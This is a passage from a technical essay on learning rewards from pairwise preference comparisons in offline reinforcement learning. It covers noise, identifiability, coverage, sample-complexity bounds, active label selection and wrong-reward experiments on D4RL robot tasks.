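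The same problem arises in deterministic tasks. HalfCheetah moves deterministically, but a policy's return is a sum over many segments. Suppose one policy runs at a steady pace worth v per second, and another alternates each second between a sprint worth 1 and a stumble worth 0. One-second comparisons don't show which policy is better, for the same reason as before. Two-second comparisons would, because each segment of the second policy would include both a sprint and a stumble. Knox and colleagues construct deterministic tasks in which comparisons fail at any fixed segment length.

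With many options, the loss can be large. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, consider a learner that has m strategies for answering a large number of questions and cannot always recognise which strategy suits which question. They prove that, for any learning algorithm, there are true values for which unlimited noiseless comparisons lead to a policy worse than the best one by a factor that grows at least as fast as √m. A strategy that is good at everything but best at nothing is especially likely to lose out. The following values fit their example:

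| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

C has the highest total, but A beats it on two of three questions and has the highest Borda score. A limited number of numerical ratings would avoid most of the loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps the factor below a constant and needs a number of ratings that grows only as the square of log m.

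The order of returns is enough to identify the best policy when one policy *dominates* the others, meaning that it is at least as likely as they are to exceed any given return. That policy has the highest average return regardless of the gaps between returns. In the medium-expert example, nearly every expert segment beats nearly every medium one, so a learner can choose between the two ways of running without knowing the sizes of the gaps. Neither the steady runner nor the sprinter dominates the other, so which has the higher average depends on those sizes.

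Noiseless one-bit labels can also be sufficient if they compare *regret* instead of returns. Regret is how far the actions in a segment fall short of optimal ones, and Knox and colleagues prove that noiseless labels comparing it determine the optimal policies. An optimal action has no regret, even when its result is unlucky. If the win is worth 11, the risky action is optimal, so both of its results beat the safe action.

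### Noise as a source of scale

Noisy labels of returns can supply the missing value of v. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the segment worth v beats the one worth 0 with probability 0.60 if v = 0.4 and 0.65 if v = 0.6. A learner can collect many labels for this pair and take the gamble if the win rate is below 0.62, the rate for v = 0.5. To hold the risk of a wrong choice to 5%, the distance d from the true rate to this threshold must be 1.645 standard errors, so that

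$$n \approx \frac{1.645^2\, p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{2.71 \times 0.235}{0.0235^2} \approx 1{,}150.$$

About 1,150 noisy labels are therefore enough to settle a question that no number of noiseless labels could. The mistakes are informative because they are more frequent when the two returns are close. Skalse and colleagues prove in general that noisy comparisons of this kind leave less ambiguity about the reward than perfect ones. According to *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), if whoever compares the segments sees everything in them, the choice probabilities for all pairs determine every return up to a shared constant, and therefore determine the optimal policy.

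The labels need the right amount of noise. Let β be the *sharpness* of the preferences, a number that multiplies the difference in returns before that difference enters the formula. The table shows how many labels comparing v with 0 are needed to tell whether v is 0.4 or 0.6, with a 5% risk of error.

| Sharpness β | Win rate if v = 0.4 | Win rate if v = 0.6 | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.510 | 0.515 | 108,000 |
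| 1 | 0.599 | 0.646 | 1,150 |
| 5 | 0.881 | 0.953 | 150 |
| 20 | 0.9997 | 0.99999 | 9,000 |
| 50 | 0.999999998 | almost exactly 1 | 1.5 billion |

The labels are nearly random when sharpness is low, and the mistakes that would reveal v almost never happen when it is high. Direct comparisons between expert and medium segments of HalfCheetah, whose returns differ by about 20, are as extreme as the last row, so they are effectively noiseless and reveal only the order.

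A learner can recover the scale if the data also include segments with returns in between. Suppose β = 50 and there are segments with returns of 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 0.4. Each beats the one below it 73% of the time, which is easy to measure. With 50 labels for each of the 20 steps, 1,000 in all, the learner can add up the estimated gaps and place v well below 0.5. Varied data such as medium-replay should therefore reveal the scale better than a mixture of two very different policies.

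In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), both numerical scores and comparisons are noisy, and the error shrinks at the same rate with either as the number of measurements grows. But the rewards in D4RL are exact, which gives the oracle an advantage that a human scorer would not have.

All of this requires knowing how the chance of a mistake depends on the gap. Wang and colleagues give a case where two different formulas fit the same choice probabilities. The best of three outcomes beats the middle one 70% of the time, the middle one beats the worst 80% of the time, and the best beats the worst 90.3% of the time. If the worst outcome is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the middle one at 0.62, while a formula made of straight lines puts it at 0.60. A gamble with a 61% chance of the best outcome and a 39% chance of the worst is therefore worse than the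 middle outcome under the first formula and better under the second. (Their proof prints the two chances the other way round, which would make the middle outcome better under both.)

Xu and colleagues present BRL's ability to work without this formula as an advantage. But a method that does not use the formula cannot choose correctly in both of these cases. Synthetic labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula by construction, but people's preferences may not follow it at all.

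For some formulas that turn values into preference probabilities, comparisons don't hold enough information even if the learner knows the formula. Zhao and colleagues consider one in which the probability that a segment is preferred is its value divided by the sum of the two segments' values. Values of 0.2 and 0.1 then give the same probability as values of 0.8 and 0.4, so a learner can infer the ratio of the two values from the labels but not the difference between them. If the strategies for one question are never compared with those for another, the learner can't tell for which question the choice of strategy matters more.

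Whitfill and Slocum (2025) object in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that real datasets usually contain one label per pair, which can't show how often labelers would prefer one segment to the other. This is true of a single pair, so a reward model can estimate that frequency only by pooling pairs it treats as similar. Its estimate of scale is therefore no better than its grouping of similar segments.

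### Information in the data and information that a method uses

Even if the labels determine v, a learning method may not recover it. Suppose that v is 0.3 and that 80% of the segments in a dataset have a return of 0, 10% have a return of v and 10% have a return of 1. The sharpness is 5, and each segment is compared with others drawn at random. The gamble is worth 0.5, so it is clearly better than v. The table shows the average label that BRL gives to each kind of segment.

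| Return | Against 0 (80%) | Against 0.3 (10%) | Against 1 (10%) | Average label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.64 | −0.99 | −0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0 | −0.94 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.88 |

By these labels, the gamble is worth (−0.16 + 0.88)/2 = 0.36, less than the 0.41 for the certain option. BRL therefore takes the certain option and gets 0.3, although the gamble would have given it 0.5 on average. More data would only bring the labels closer to these averages. The segment worth 0.3 gets a high label because it is mostly compared with segments worth 0, and it beats them nearly as reliably as the segment worth 1 does. If the three kinds of segment were equally common, the labels would be −0.54, −0.10 and 0.64, and BRL would correctly choose the gamble.

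A Bradley–Terry model fit to the same data finds the right value of v. The segment worth v beats the one worth 0 in 81.8% of comparisons, which gives log-odds of 1.5, and the segment worth 1 beats the one worth v in 97.1%, which gives log-odds of 3.5. The learner can therefore place v at 1.5/(1.5 + 3.5) = 0.3 of the way from 0 to 1 without knowing the sharpness. If it knows the sharpness, a few hundred random pairs are enough to show that v is below 0.5.

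*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that Bradley–Terry training minimises the mismatch between true and predicted choice probabilities, weighted by how often each pair occurs. If the model can match all the probabilities, the mismatch is zero with any weights, so the proportions of the dataset don't distort the fit. In BRL, by contrast, the weights go into the labels themselves.

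The fit is simple here because it has to estimate only three values. On D4RL, where a reward model has to estimate far more, BRL usually scored higher. The example shows only that a method can fail on sufficient data. A method can also succeed without enough information. With noiseless labels, for example, a learner that always takes the certain option is right whenever v is above 0.5, even though it has no information about v.

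### Rewards that the comparisons cannot distinguish

Skalse and colleagues work out exactly what several kinds of comparison leave undetermined about the reward function, assuming unlimited data. For noiseless comparisons of segments, they give only bounds, because the answer depends on the task.

| What is compared | What remains undetermined | Can this change the optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
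| Segments of any length, with Bradley–Terry noise | Rewards for impossible transitions | No |
| Whole trajectories, with Bradley–Terry noise | Potential shaping; rewards for unreachable transitions | No |
| Segments of any length, without noise | At least the scale; in some tasks, any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero | Yes |
| Gambles between whole trajectories, without noise | Potential shaping; the scale; rewards for unreachable transitions | No |

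Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. For example, a robot might get a bonus for climbing and an equal penalty for coming down. The additions cancel over a whole trajectory, except for a term that depends on the starting state. If that term is the same for all starting states, comparing whole trajectories can't reveal the shaping. This does no harm, because the shaping doesn't change how policies rank.

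The "no" entries hold only in the environment that produced the data. If a transition is impossible there but possible in another environment, the comparisons contain no information about its reward.

The first row also relies on comparing segments of different lengths, which experiments rarely do. If both segments have 20 steps, a constant c added to every reward cancels out of the difference between their total rewards. Knox and colleagues show that this constant can reverse the optimal policy when episodes vary in length. In a maze where every step has a reward of −1, the best policy takes the shortest way out. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1, and the best policy then never leaves. Comparing a 20-step segment with a 10-step one would reveal the constant, because it would add 10c to the difference in total reward.

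HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so the constant makes no difference there. Hopper and Walker2d episodes end when the robot falls, and their true rewards include a bonus for each step it stays upright. BRL's labels average zero, so a robot whose segments lose more comparisons than they win would get a higher total by falling immediately.

This may explain part of BRL's deficit on medium-replay data. In Xu and colleagues' results, BRL trails the oracle by 107 points in total, of which HalfCheetah accounts for less than one (61.7 against 62.6), Hopper for 66 and Walker2d for 40. Noise in the win rates should have lowered the HalfCheetah score too. The reward model, whose constant is equally arbitrary, shows a similar pattern, scoring 57.4 on HalfCheetah, 24.4 on Hopper and 13.3 on Walker2d. On medium-expert data, BRL matched the oracle on Hopper and Walker2d, the two robots that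 can fall, perhaps because expert segments have positive labels on average, which makes it worthwhile to stay upright. Other differences between the robots could produce the same pattern. Replacing the labels +1 and −1 with 2 and 0 would be a simple test, since it preserves every preference and makes falling unattractive.

### Groups of segments that are never compared

A constant can also differ between groups of segments. Suppose a robot can take a flat path or a hilly one, and the dataset compares flat segments only with flat ones and hilly segments only with hilly ones. Adding 5 to the return of every hilly segment changes none of the choice probabilities, so even unlimited noisy labels cannot determine which path to take. Enough labels comparing one flat segment with one hilly segment would determine the difference between the groups.

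Language models are usually trained on data of this kind, because people compare two answers to the same prompt. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes that such comparisons determine the reward only up to an offset for each prompt. The offset does not change which policy is best, since a model can choose its answer but not the prompt.

The relative importance of the prompts matters if improving one answer makes another worse. Whitfill and Slocum give an example in which one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while another makes two improvements worth 0.2 each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts. They prove that no algorithm can always find the best model from such wins and losses alone. If the comparisons had Bradley–Terry noise with the same sharpness on every prompt, one could in principle infer the sizes of the improvements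 from the win rates. But with a gap of 100, the better answer would almost never lose, so the size of the gap would be hard to estimate.

Comparisons among N segments can determine at most N − 1 independent differences in return, and they determine all of them only if a chain of comparisons connects every segment to every other. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) tested the effect of missing connections in simulated choices between gambles. It found that the same accuracy took fewer comparisons when those comparisons determined all N − 1 differences.

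The main D4RL experiments are far from this condition. If 5,000 separate segments form 2,500 pairs and each segment occurs only once, no comparison links one pair to another, so the labels alone don't determine how segments from different pairs compare. The labels are informative about a policy only if the learner assumes that similar states and actions have similar rewards.

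## How many comparisons are needed, and of which behaviour

Statistical theory makes the assumption about similar states and actions precise by fixing a class of candidate reward functions in advance, such as all those a given neural network can represent. If the true reward belongs to the class, each label is evidence against the candidates that predicted it badly, and therefore against their predictions for segments that nobody compared. The number of labels a learner needs then depends on the size of the class, the preference formula and which behaviour the pairs contain.

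### A cautious learner

The cautious method that Zhan and colleagues analyse has three steps:

1. Find the reward function in the class that gives the recorded preferences the highest probability (the maximum-likelihood fit).
2. Keep every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of the best.
3. Score each policy by its return minus the return of the recorded behaviour, using whichever of the kept reward functions makes this difference smallest. Choose the policy with the highest score.

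Suppose a dataset contains 100 comparisons of the same two segments, and the first segment wins 60 of them. The best-fitting difference in return is 0.41. With a margin of 2, the learner keeps every difference from about 0 to 0.8. With 10,000 comparisons and the same win rate, it keeps only those from 0.36 to 0.45.

Subtracting the return of the recorded behaviour removes the constant that comparisons cannot determine. It also guarantees that the learned policy is at least as good as the recorded behaviour, however few labels there are, if the true reward is among the kept reward functions. This is because the recorded behaviour scores zero under every reward function, so the policy with the highest score gets at least zero.

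How much better it is depends on the number of labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall against a target policy is limited by

$$J(\pi_{\text{target}}) - J(\hat\pi) \le c\, C_r\, \kappa \sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{N}},$$

where N is the number of labelled pairs, c is a constant, and 𝒩 is roughly the number of reward functions in the class that predict noticeably different preferences. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many labels. The size of the class matters much less, since squaring 𝒩 at most doubles the labels needed. The factor κ depends on the preference formula and can be enormous.

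C_r, a measure of coverage, limits how wrong a reward function can be about the target policy if it is nearly right about the labelled pairs. When the recorded behaviour is the reference, C_r is at most the square root of the *trajectory coverage*, the largest ratio between how often the target policy produces a whole trajectory and how often the data contain it. Half of the trajectories in medium-expert data come from the expert, so this ratio is at most 2 for the expert policy.

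For a policy that isn't in the mixture, the ratio can grow very quickly with length. If the recorded behaviour agrees with the target's action 99% of the time at every step, it matches the target for 20 steps in a row 82% of the time, but for 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. The trajectory coverage is therefore 1.2 for 20 steps and about 23,000 for 1,000 steps, even though the ratio at each step is at most about 1.01.

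A small class of rewards can make C_r much smaller than this. If the HalfCheetah reward is known to be speed minus c times effort, any pairs that differ enough in effort help to determine c, and the learner can then use c to score a stride that nobody recorded. The learner also needs a model of how the robot responds to its actions. Zhan and colleagues first assume this model is given, then add a second term to the guarantee for learning it from the data. Learning the model requires no labels, so unlabelled behaviour can help.

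To make the third step practical to compute, Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed margin with a penalty for fitting the labels badly. Training can then alternate between two networks, updating the policy to raise its score and the reward to lower that score. The guarantee covers the exact method but not this approximation.

### When errors cancel within a trajectory

With a reward at every step, an offline learner needs data that cover the individual states and actions of the target policy. Zhan and colleagues prove that such data are not always enough when the learner learns from comparisons instead. Their counterexample has two steps, one state and two actions, A and B. One action is worth 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which is which.

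| Sequence | Share of the data | Return if A is worth 1 | Return if B is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| B, A | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| A, A | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| B, B | 0% | 0 | 2 |

Each action makes up half of the data at each step, so the step-by-step coverage is only 2. But the two recorded sequences always tie, so each label is equally likely to favour either one. The best policy earns 2, and any learner loses at least 1 on average in one of the two cases, no matter how many labels it has.

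Zhan and colleagues present this as a theoretical separation between preference-based and ordinary offline reinforcement learning, since a single trajectory with its step rewards would show which action is better. But the difficulty comes from adding up the rewards in each trajectory, not from comparing trajectories. A learner that saw the exact return of every trajectory would see a 1 each time, and it couldn't tell which action is better either. Comparisons of single steps would soon show the better action, and so would comparisons of simulated behaviour. A learner that knows how the environment works can simulate taking A twice and taking B twice, then ask for labels comparing the two. Their returns differ by 2, so under the Bradley–Terry formula the majority of three labels is right 96% of the time.

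*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that step-by-step coverage is enough, whether the labels are each trajectory's total reward or only Bradley–Terry comparisons. Learning from total rewards instead of a reward at every step increases the data needed by at most a factor that grows as some power of the number of steps.

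The two results differ in what they assume about the data. Jia and colleagues assume that the policy that generated the data chose each action based only on the current state. The counterexample has one state, so such a policy, if it picked A half of the time, would choose A twice in a quarter of its trajectories and B twice in another quarter. Comparisons with those trajectories would reveal the better action. For a policy to produce only A then B and B then A, its second action has to depend on its first. Zhan and colleagues allow this because they don't restrict the recorded trajectories in this way.

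The proof by Jia and colleagues shows why memory matters. A fitted reward could be too high early in a trajectory and too low later on, so that the errors cancel in the total. But if many recorded trajectories pass through the same state and the recorded policy has no memory, what happens after that state doesn't depend on what happened before it. An early stretch with a large error will then sometimes be followed by a later stretch that doesn't cancel it, and the total will be wrong. So the totals can be accurate only if the error before the state is nearly the same on every route to it, and the error after the state is nearly the same on every route from it. In that case, the totals will also be accurate for a new policy that combines these early and late stretches differently.

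One can also remove the conflict by counting the memory as part of the state. In the counterexample, the state after A then differs from the state after B. The recorded policy now depends only on the current state, but the data never include action A in the state that follows A, so even step-by-step coverage fails. Both results are consistent with requiring the data to cover the target's actions in each state, where the state includes everything the recorded policy depended on. Jia and colleagues note that for a language model, the state is all the text so far, which makes step-by-step coverage the same as trajectory coverage.

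The D4RL medium datasets satisfy the assumption because each was produced by a single policy that depends only on the current state. Medium-expert and medium-replay data violate it because they mix several policies, and the earlier steps of a trajectory reveal which policy was acting. This does little harm in medium-expert data if the aim is to match the expert, because the data include the expert's complete trajectories. In medium-replay data, a policy that combines the good parts of many attempts is more exposed to errors that cancelled within each attempt.

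The usual two-stage method does not revise its reward model after the first stage. In the analysis by Jia and colleagues, that model must therefore be accurate for every policy the offline algorithm might choose, not only the target, whichever offline algorithm is used. With pessimism about the reward, as in the third step of the cautious method, the data need only cover the target. Jia and colleagues conclude that if step rewards do better than totals in practice, the cause is probably the algorithms rather than a lack of information in the labels. BRL's lead over the reward model on HalfCheetah medium-expert also suggests this.

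### The price of one label per trajectory

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out how many trajectories a learner needs when each has only a single label. A trajectory has H steps, each with a true reward between 0 and 1, and the learner sees only one noisy score between 0 and H whose average is the return. With n trajectories and step-by-step coverage C, their algorithm's shortfall scales as H²√(C/n), apart from logarithmic factors, so reducing it to ε takes a number of trajectories proportional to H⁴C/ε². They also prove that, in general, any algorithm needs at least on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories, even when C is only 2.

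For data with a reward at every step, they cite a lower limit on the number of trajectories proportional to H³/ε². With only a single score, the number of trajectories required is therefore H times larger, or the shortfall is √H times larger for the same number of trajectories. If ε = 1, ignoring constant factors, the requirement rises from 8,000 trajectories to 160,000 for H = 20, the length of a D4RL segment. For H = 1,000, the length of a HalfCheetah episode, it rises from a billion to a trillion. These figures show how the requirement grows and are not estimates for a particular robot. The proof of the lower limit applies only to datasets of at least 64H² trajectories, and the loss it guarantees for them is less than one part in 8,000 of the maximum return.

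The hard case in the proof has two actions at each step, one of which is better by an amount Δ, and neither affects what comes next. Each trajectory's score is either 0 or H, with probabilities set so that the average score equals the expected total reward. To find the better action at one step, the learner can compare the average scores of the trajectories that took each action. A score has a standard deviation of about H/2, so the difference between the averages has a standard error of about H/√n. If Δ is no larger than this, the learner will choose the worse action at a good share of the H steps, and its loss will be on the order of HΔ, which is H²/√n when Δ is about H/√n.

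The noise in this particular label contributes a great deal to the extra factor, which Ren and Xie attribute to compressing H rewards into one label. A calculation for other labels in the same environment shows this. The table assumes that the better action is worth 0.6 and the worse one 0.4. It gives the amount of data a learner needs to pick the better action at a given step with 95% probability if it only compares averages.

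| Label | H = 20 | H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A noisy reward of 0 or 1 at every step | 65 trajectories | 65 trajectories |
| The exact return of each trajectory | 51 trajectories | 2,700 trajectories |
| A noisy score of 0 or H for each trajectory | 27,000 trajectories | 68 million trajectories |
| A Bradley–Terry comparison of two trajectories | 640 pairs | 4,900 pairs |

With exact returns, the only noise comes from the actions at the other steps, and the number of labels needed grows in proportion to H, compared with H² for the noisy score. A comparison gives only one bit, but it also does much better than the noisy score here because the randomness in the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't increase with the length of the trajectory. The learner in the last row only averages BRL's +1 and −1 labels separately for the two actions. Ren and Xie's lower bound therefore applies to noisy scores and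 doesn't establish that comparisons need H⁴/ε² labels.

### When preferences are nearly certain

For Bradley–Terry comparisons, Ren and Xie prove only an upper limit. The leading term is again H²√(C/n), but with an additional factor that they treat as a constant of the preference model. For preferences with sharpness β, it multiplies the number of labels by 1 + 1/α, where

$$\frac{1}{\alpha} = \frac{2\left(e^{\beta H} + 2 + e^{-\beta H}\right)}{\beta^2}.$$

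This "constant" depends on the horizon, and it is never small:

| Sharpness β | Factor for H = 20 | Factor for H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0024 | 1.4 million | 4.6 million |
| 0.12 | 1,800 | 2 × 10⁵⁴ |
| 1 | 970 million | 4 × 10⁴³⁴ |

The factor is large when preferences are very blunt, because the choices are then nearly random, and when they are sharp, because the exponential term becomes very large. It is smallest when β is about 2.4/H, where it is still about 4.6H². The guarantee therefore requires a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as H⁶, although its leading term has the same form as for scores. No matching lower bound exists, so the number actually needed may be far smaller, as it was in the table of labels above.

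The other two analyses have the same exponential factor in different forms. In Zhan and colleagues' guarantee, the number of labels grows with κ², where κ is one divided by the lowest slope of the preference curve. If returns can differ by at most R, the Bradley–Terry formula gives κ = e^R + 2 + e^(−R), which is 9.5 for R = 2 and 490 million for R = 20. Jia and colleagues regard this dependence as a basic property of the Bradley–Terry model, not a weakness of their proof. When labels are nearly certain, they show which return is higher but hardly anything about the size of the gap.

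The guarantees must hold even for datasets in which the outcome of every informative comparison is nearly certain, and they require the learner to recover the size of the difference in return from those comparisons. In practice, comparisons with segments of intermediate return may reveal that size, or knowing which segment is better may be enough to choose the policy.

On D4RL, the exponential factor makes the guarantees too weak to explain why BRL matched the oracle. After Xu and colleagues' rescaling, the returns of two 20-step segments can differ by up to 40, which makes κ about 2 × 10¹⁷. No dataset could be large enough to make the bound useful, yet BRL did as well as the oracle on medium-expert data, where it mainly had to tell expert segments from medium ones.

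One way to avoid the exponential factor, which Zhan and colleagues also consider, is to have labellers compare two actions in the same state by the return that would follow if the optimal policy took over afterwards. κ then depends on how much one action can change the return, instead of how much two whole trajectories can differ. If a single action changes the return by at most 2 while trajectories differ by up to 20, κ falls from 490 million to 9.5. Coverage also becomes easier, because the data only have to include the states that the optimal policy visits, with its own action and a wide enough choice of alternatives in each. But labelling becomes harder, because the labeller has to know how well the optimal policy would do after each action. Like the regret labels that Knox and colleagues studied, these labels contain information about optimal behaviour that a sum of recorded rewards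 does not.

Asking for the same comparison many times can also yield something close to a reward. Wang and colleagues prove that a learner that can interact with its environment can use this method to run existing reward-based algorithms with little overhead. The learner has each new trajectory compared many times with one fixed reference trajectory, converts the win rate into a difference in return, and passes the result to an algorithm that tolerates small errors in its rewards. It skips the comparisons when earlier answers already determine the result. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, measuring a difference of 1 with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 510 labels, but a difference of 10 takes 2.2 million. The reference trajectory should therefore be about as good as the trajectories it is compared with. An offline dataset with one label per pair doesn't allow these repeated measurements.

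### Success only if every step succeeds

All these results assume that the goal is a sum of rewards. Ren and Xie also study tasks in which a trajectory is worth 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, as in a proof, where one wrong step invalidates the whole. Their example again has two actions at each of H steps, but now exactly one of the two is right. The recorded policy chooses at random, and the label shows only whether the whole trajectory succeeded.

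Each action occurs in half of the data, so the step-by-step coverage is 2, as good as before. But only one trajectory in 2^H succeeds, or about one in a million for H = 20. The failures provide almost no information, because a trajectory with one mistake gets the same label as one with 20. Ren and Xie prove that with 2^(H−2) trajectories or fewer, any learner can fall at least 1/8 short of the best policy's success rate of 1. This limit is 262,144 trajectories for 20 steps and about 280 trillion for 50. If every step were labelled, one trajectory would be enough, because if an action is wrong, the other must be right.

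Comparisons don't help, because two failed trajectories tie and either is equally likely to be labelled the better one. Jia and colleagues' argument doesn't apply either, even though the recorded policy has no memory. It requires an error at one step to change the total reward by the same amount whatever happens at the other steps. Here, a step affects the outcome only if all the others succeed.

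Better recorded behaviour helps. If the recorded policy takes the right action 95% of the time, 36% of its 20-step trajectories succeed, and a learner can learn from those. The trajectory coverage falls from about a million to 2.8, while the step-by-step coverage only falls from 2 to 1.05. The recorded policy would have to be right 99.9% of the time to succeed about as often over 1,000 steps.

Ren and Xie also describe outcomes other than sums for which the number of trajectories needed grows only as a power of H. The main condition is that different step rewards must lead to noticeably different outcomes on the recorded behaviour. In the all-steps example they almost never do, because two candidates for the right sequence give different outcomes on only two of the 2^H possible trajectories.

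### Choosing which pairs to label

The guarantees for offline data assume pairs drawn at random, but a learner that can choose its questions may need far fewer. In the method of Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, the recorded behaviour is fixed and unlabelled at first, and the learner decides which pairs to have labelled. It repeats four steps:

1. Train several reward models on different random samples of the labels collected so far.
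2. Train a value function for each reward model with an offline algorithm such as IQL.
3. Find the two trajectories on whose difference in value the value functions disagree most.
4. Get a label for that pair and update all the models.

The disagreement between value functions i and j about trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ is

$$\left|\left(V_i(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_1)\right) - \left(V_i(\tau_2) - V_j(\tau_2)\right)\right|.$$

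If one function assigns the two trajectories values of 8 and 3 and the other assigns 4 and 5, the disagreement is |(8 − 4) − (3 − 5)| = 6. The functions rank the trajectories in opposite orders, so the label will be evidence against one of them. If the second function assigns 6 and 1 instead, the disagreement is 0. Both functions then put the first trajectory 5 above the second, so a comparison couldn't distinguish them even though their values differ.

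Shin and colleagues' earlier approach includes choosing pairs on which the reward models disagree. Yang and colleagues object that this can use labels on parts of the reward that don't affect the best policy, such as exactly how bad different kinds of fall are. They instead select for the information that a policy needs, in line with the definition of sufficient information. They argue that the number of labels needed then depends on the complexity of the possible value functions, which is often much lower than that of the possible reward functions.

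OPRIDE also limits the damage from errors in the learned reward through a form of pessimism about that reward. It uses a smaller discount factor where the value functions disagree most about a recorded state and action, so that doubtful predictions about the distant future count for less. A reward 100 steps ahead keeps 37% of its size with a discount factor of 0.99, but less than 0.003% with a factor of 0.9.

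Yang and colleagues report strong results with as few as ten labels on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The method still depends on the recorded data, because it can only collect labels for trajectories in that data. In the two-step counterexample, it would find no disagreement between the two possible rewards, because both give the recorded sequences the same value. It can also miss an error that all its reward models share.

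Ten binary labels allow only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of answers. With the dataset and random numbers fixed, the procedure can therefore produce at most 1,024 different policies, and the answers only select one of them. Everything else about how the arm moves comes from the recorded behaviour and the algorithm.

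## Whether the recorded behaviour does the work

If the recorded behaviour and the algorithm already determine most of how a robot moves, a policy trained on preferences could match one trained on the true rewards because neither policy depends much on the rewards. A wrong-reward control can test this by training the same algorithm on the same states and actions, but with rewards that are zero, constant, random or negated.

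Li, Misra and colleagues ran such controls on a large scale in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and found that wrong rewards often lead to good policies. On the medium data for Hopper, one algorithm scored 84.8 with the true rewards and 94.0 with a reward of zero at every step. It scored 91.5 with negated rewards, which penalise the robot for moving forward and for staying upright.

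### How pessimism can replace a reward

A pessimistic algorithm looks ahead when it decides what to avoid. An action that is common in the record still gets a low value if it leads to a state where the record stops. Li and colleagues call the resulting tendency to stay within the data for a whole episode a *survival instinct*. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm, trained with any reward r̃, comes close to solving

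$$\max_\pi J_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to } \pi \text{ never leaving the recorded states and actions.}$$

The reward then only affects the choice among policies that stay within the data. If all of those policies are good, the learned policy will be good whatever the reward. Li and colleagues say that such data have a *positive bias*. The simplest case is data recorded only from an optimal policy. Staying within that data means acting optimally, so plain imitation would also succeed.

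Their grid-world example shows that a pessimistic algorithm can succeed with wrong rewards even when most of the recorded behaviour is bad. An agent on a five-by-five grid has 20 steps to reach a key without touching lava. The true reward is +1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other action. The data consist of 100 copies of an optimal route and 400 copies of a route that ends in lava. Imitation follows the more common route into the lava and gets a return of −1.19. The pessimistic algorithm gets the best possible return, 0.92, whether it was trained on true, zero, random or negated rewards.

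It succeeded because the recording stops when the agent touches lava, whereas an agent that reaches the key can stay there until the episode ends. The algorithm assigns a very low value to any future that the record doesn't include. The table shows what happens if that value is −3 and omits the small step rewards.

| Reward in the data | Value of the lava route | Value of the key route |
|---|---|---|
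| True | −1 − 3 = −4 | 1 |
| Zero | 0 − 3 = −3 | 0 |
| Negated | 1 − 3 = −2 | −1 |

The key route scores higher every time. If the unknown future had a value of only −1, the lava route would score 0 under the negated reward and the key route −1, so the pessimism must outweigh the reward.

Li and colleagues call this kind of positive bias a *length bias*, meaning that longer trajectories are better ones. Data with wrong rewards can therefore still contain information about the task. Whoever decided that lava ends the recording had already judged that touching lava is bad. The rule that ends Hopper and Walker2d episodes after a fall has a similar effect, but HalfCheetah has no such rule.

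In the wrong-reward runs for Hopper and Walker2d, Li and colleagues also deleted the steps in which the robot falls. Otherwise, the data would have included falls and how they end, and the algorithm could have learned to fall while staying within the data.

### Where wrong rewards succeed and fail

The experiments covered 15 D4RL datasets, 15 simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World and 16 datasets for safe control. Li and colleagues tested five algorithms. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, IQL and CQL are more widely used, and the decision transformer imitates actions that fit a chosen return. The researchers trained about 16,000 agents, including those used only to choose settings. The table shows the scores for ATAC.

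| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Imitation | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 64.8 | 53.6 | 104.2 | 106.4 | 92.2 | 90.4 |
| Walker2d medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |

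On Hopper medium, the recorded policy stayed upright for 457 steps on average. The policy trained with zero rewards stayed upright for nearly all 1,000 steps. It also travelled a long way, because the recorded policy stayed upright by hopping forward.

Policies trained on wrong rewards do worse on the medium-replay data, which come from many policies of different skill. Those data contain several ways to stay upright, some much slower than others, and a learner needs rewards to distinguish them. Wider coverage therefore lets a learner find a better policy with the true rewards, but gives it less guidance without them. On Hopper, true rewards score 101.5 on medium-replay and 84.8 on medium, while zero rewards score 65.7 on medium-replay and 94.0 on medium.

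Wrong rewards also fail on most HalfCheetah data. CQL policies trained on them scored about 43 on medium and 32 to 38 on medium-replay, close to imitation. CQL policies trained on the true rewards scored at least 57 on medium and about 48 on medium-replay.

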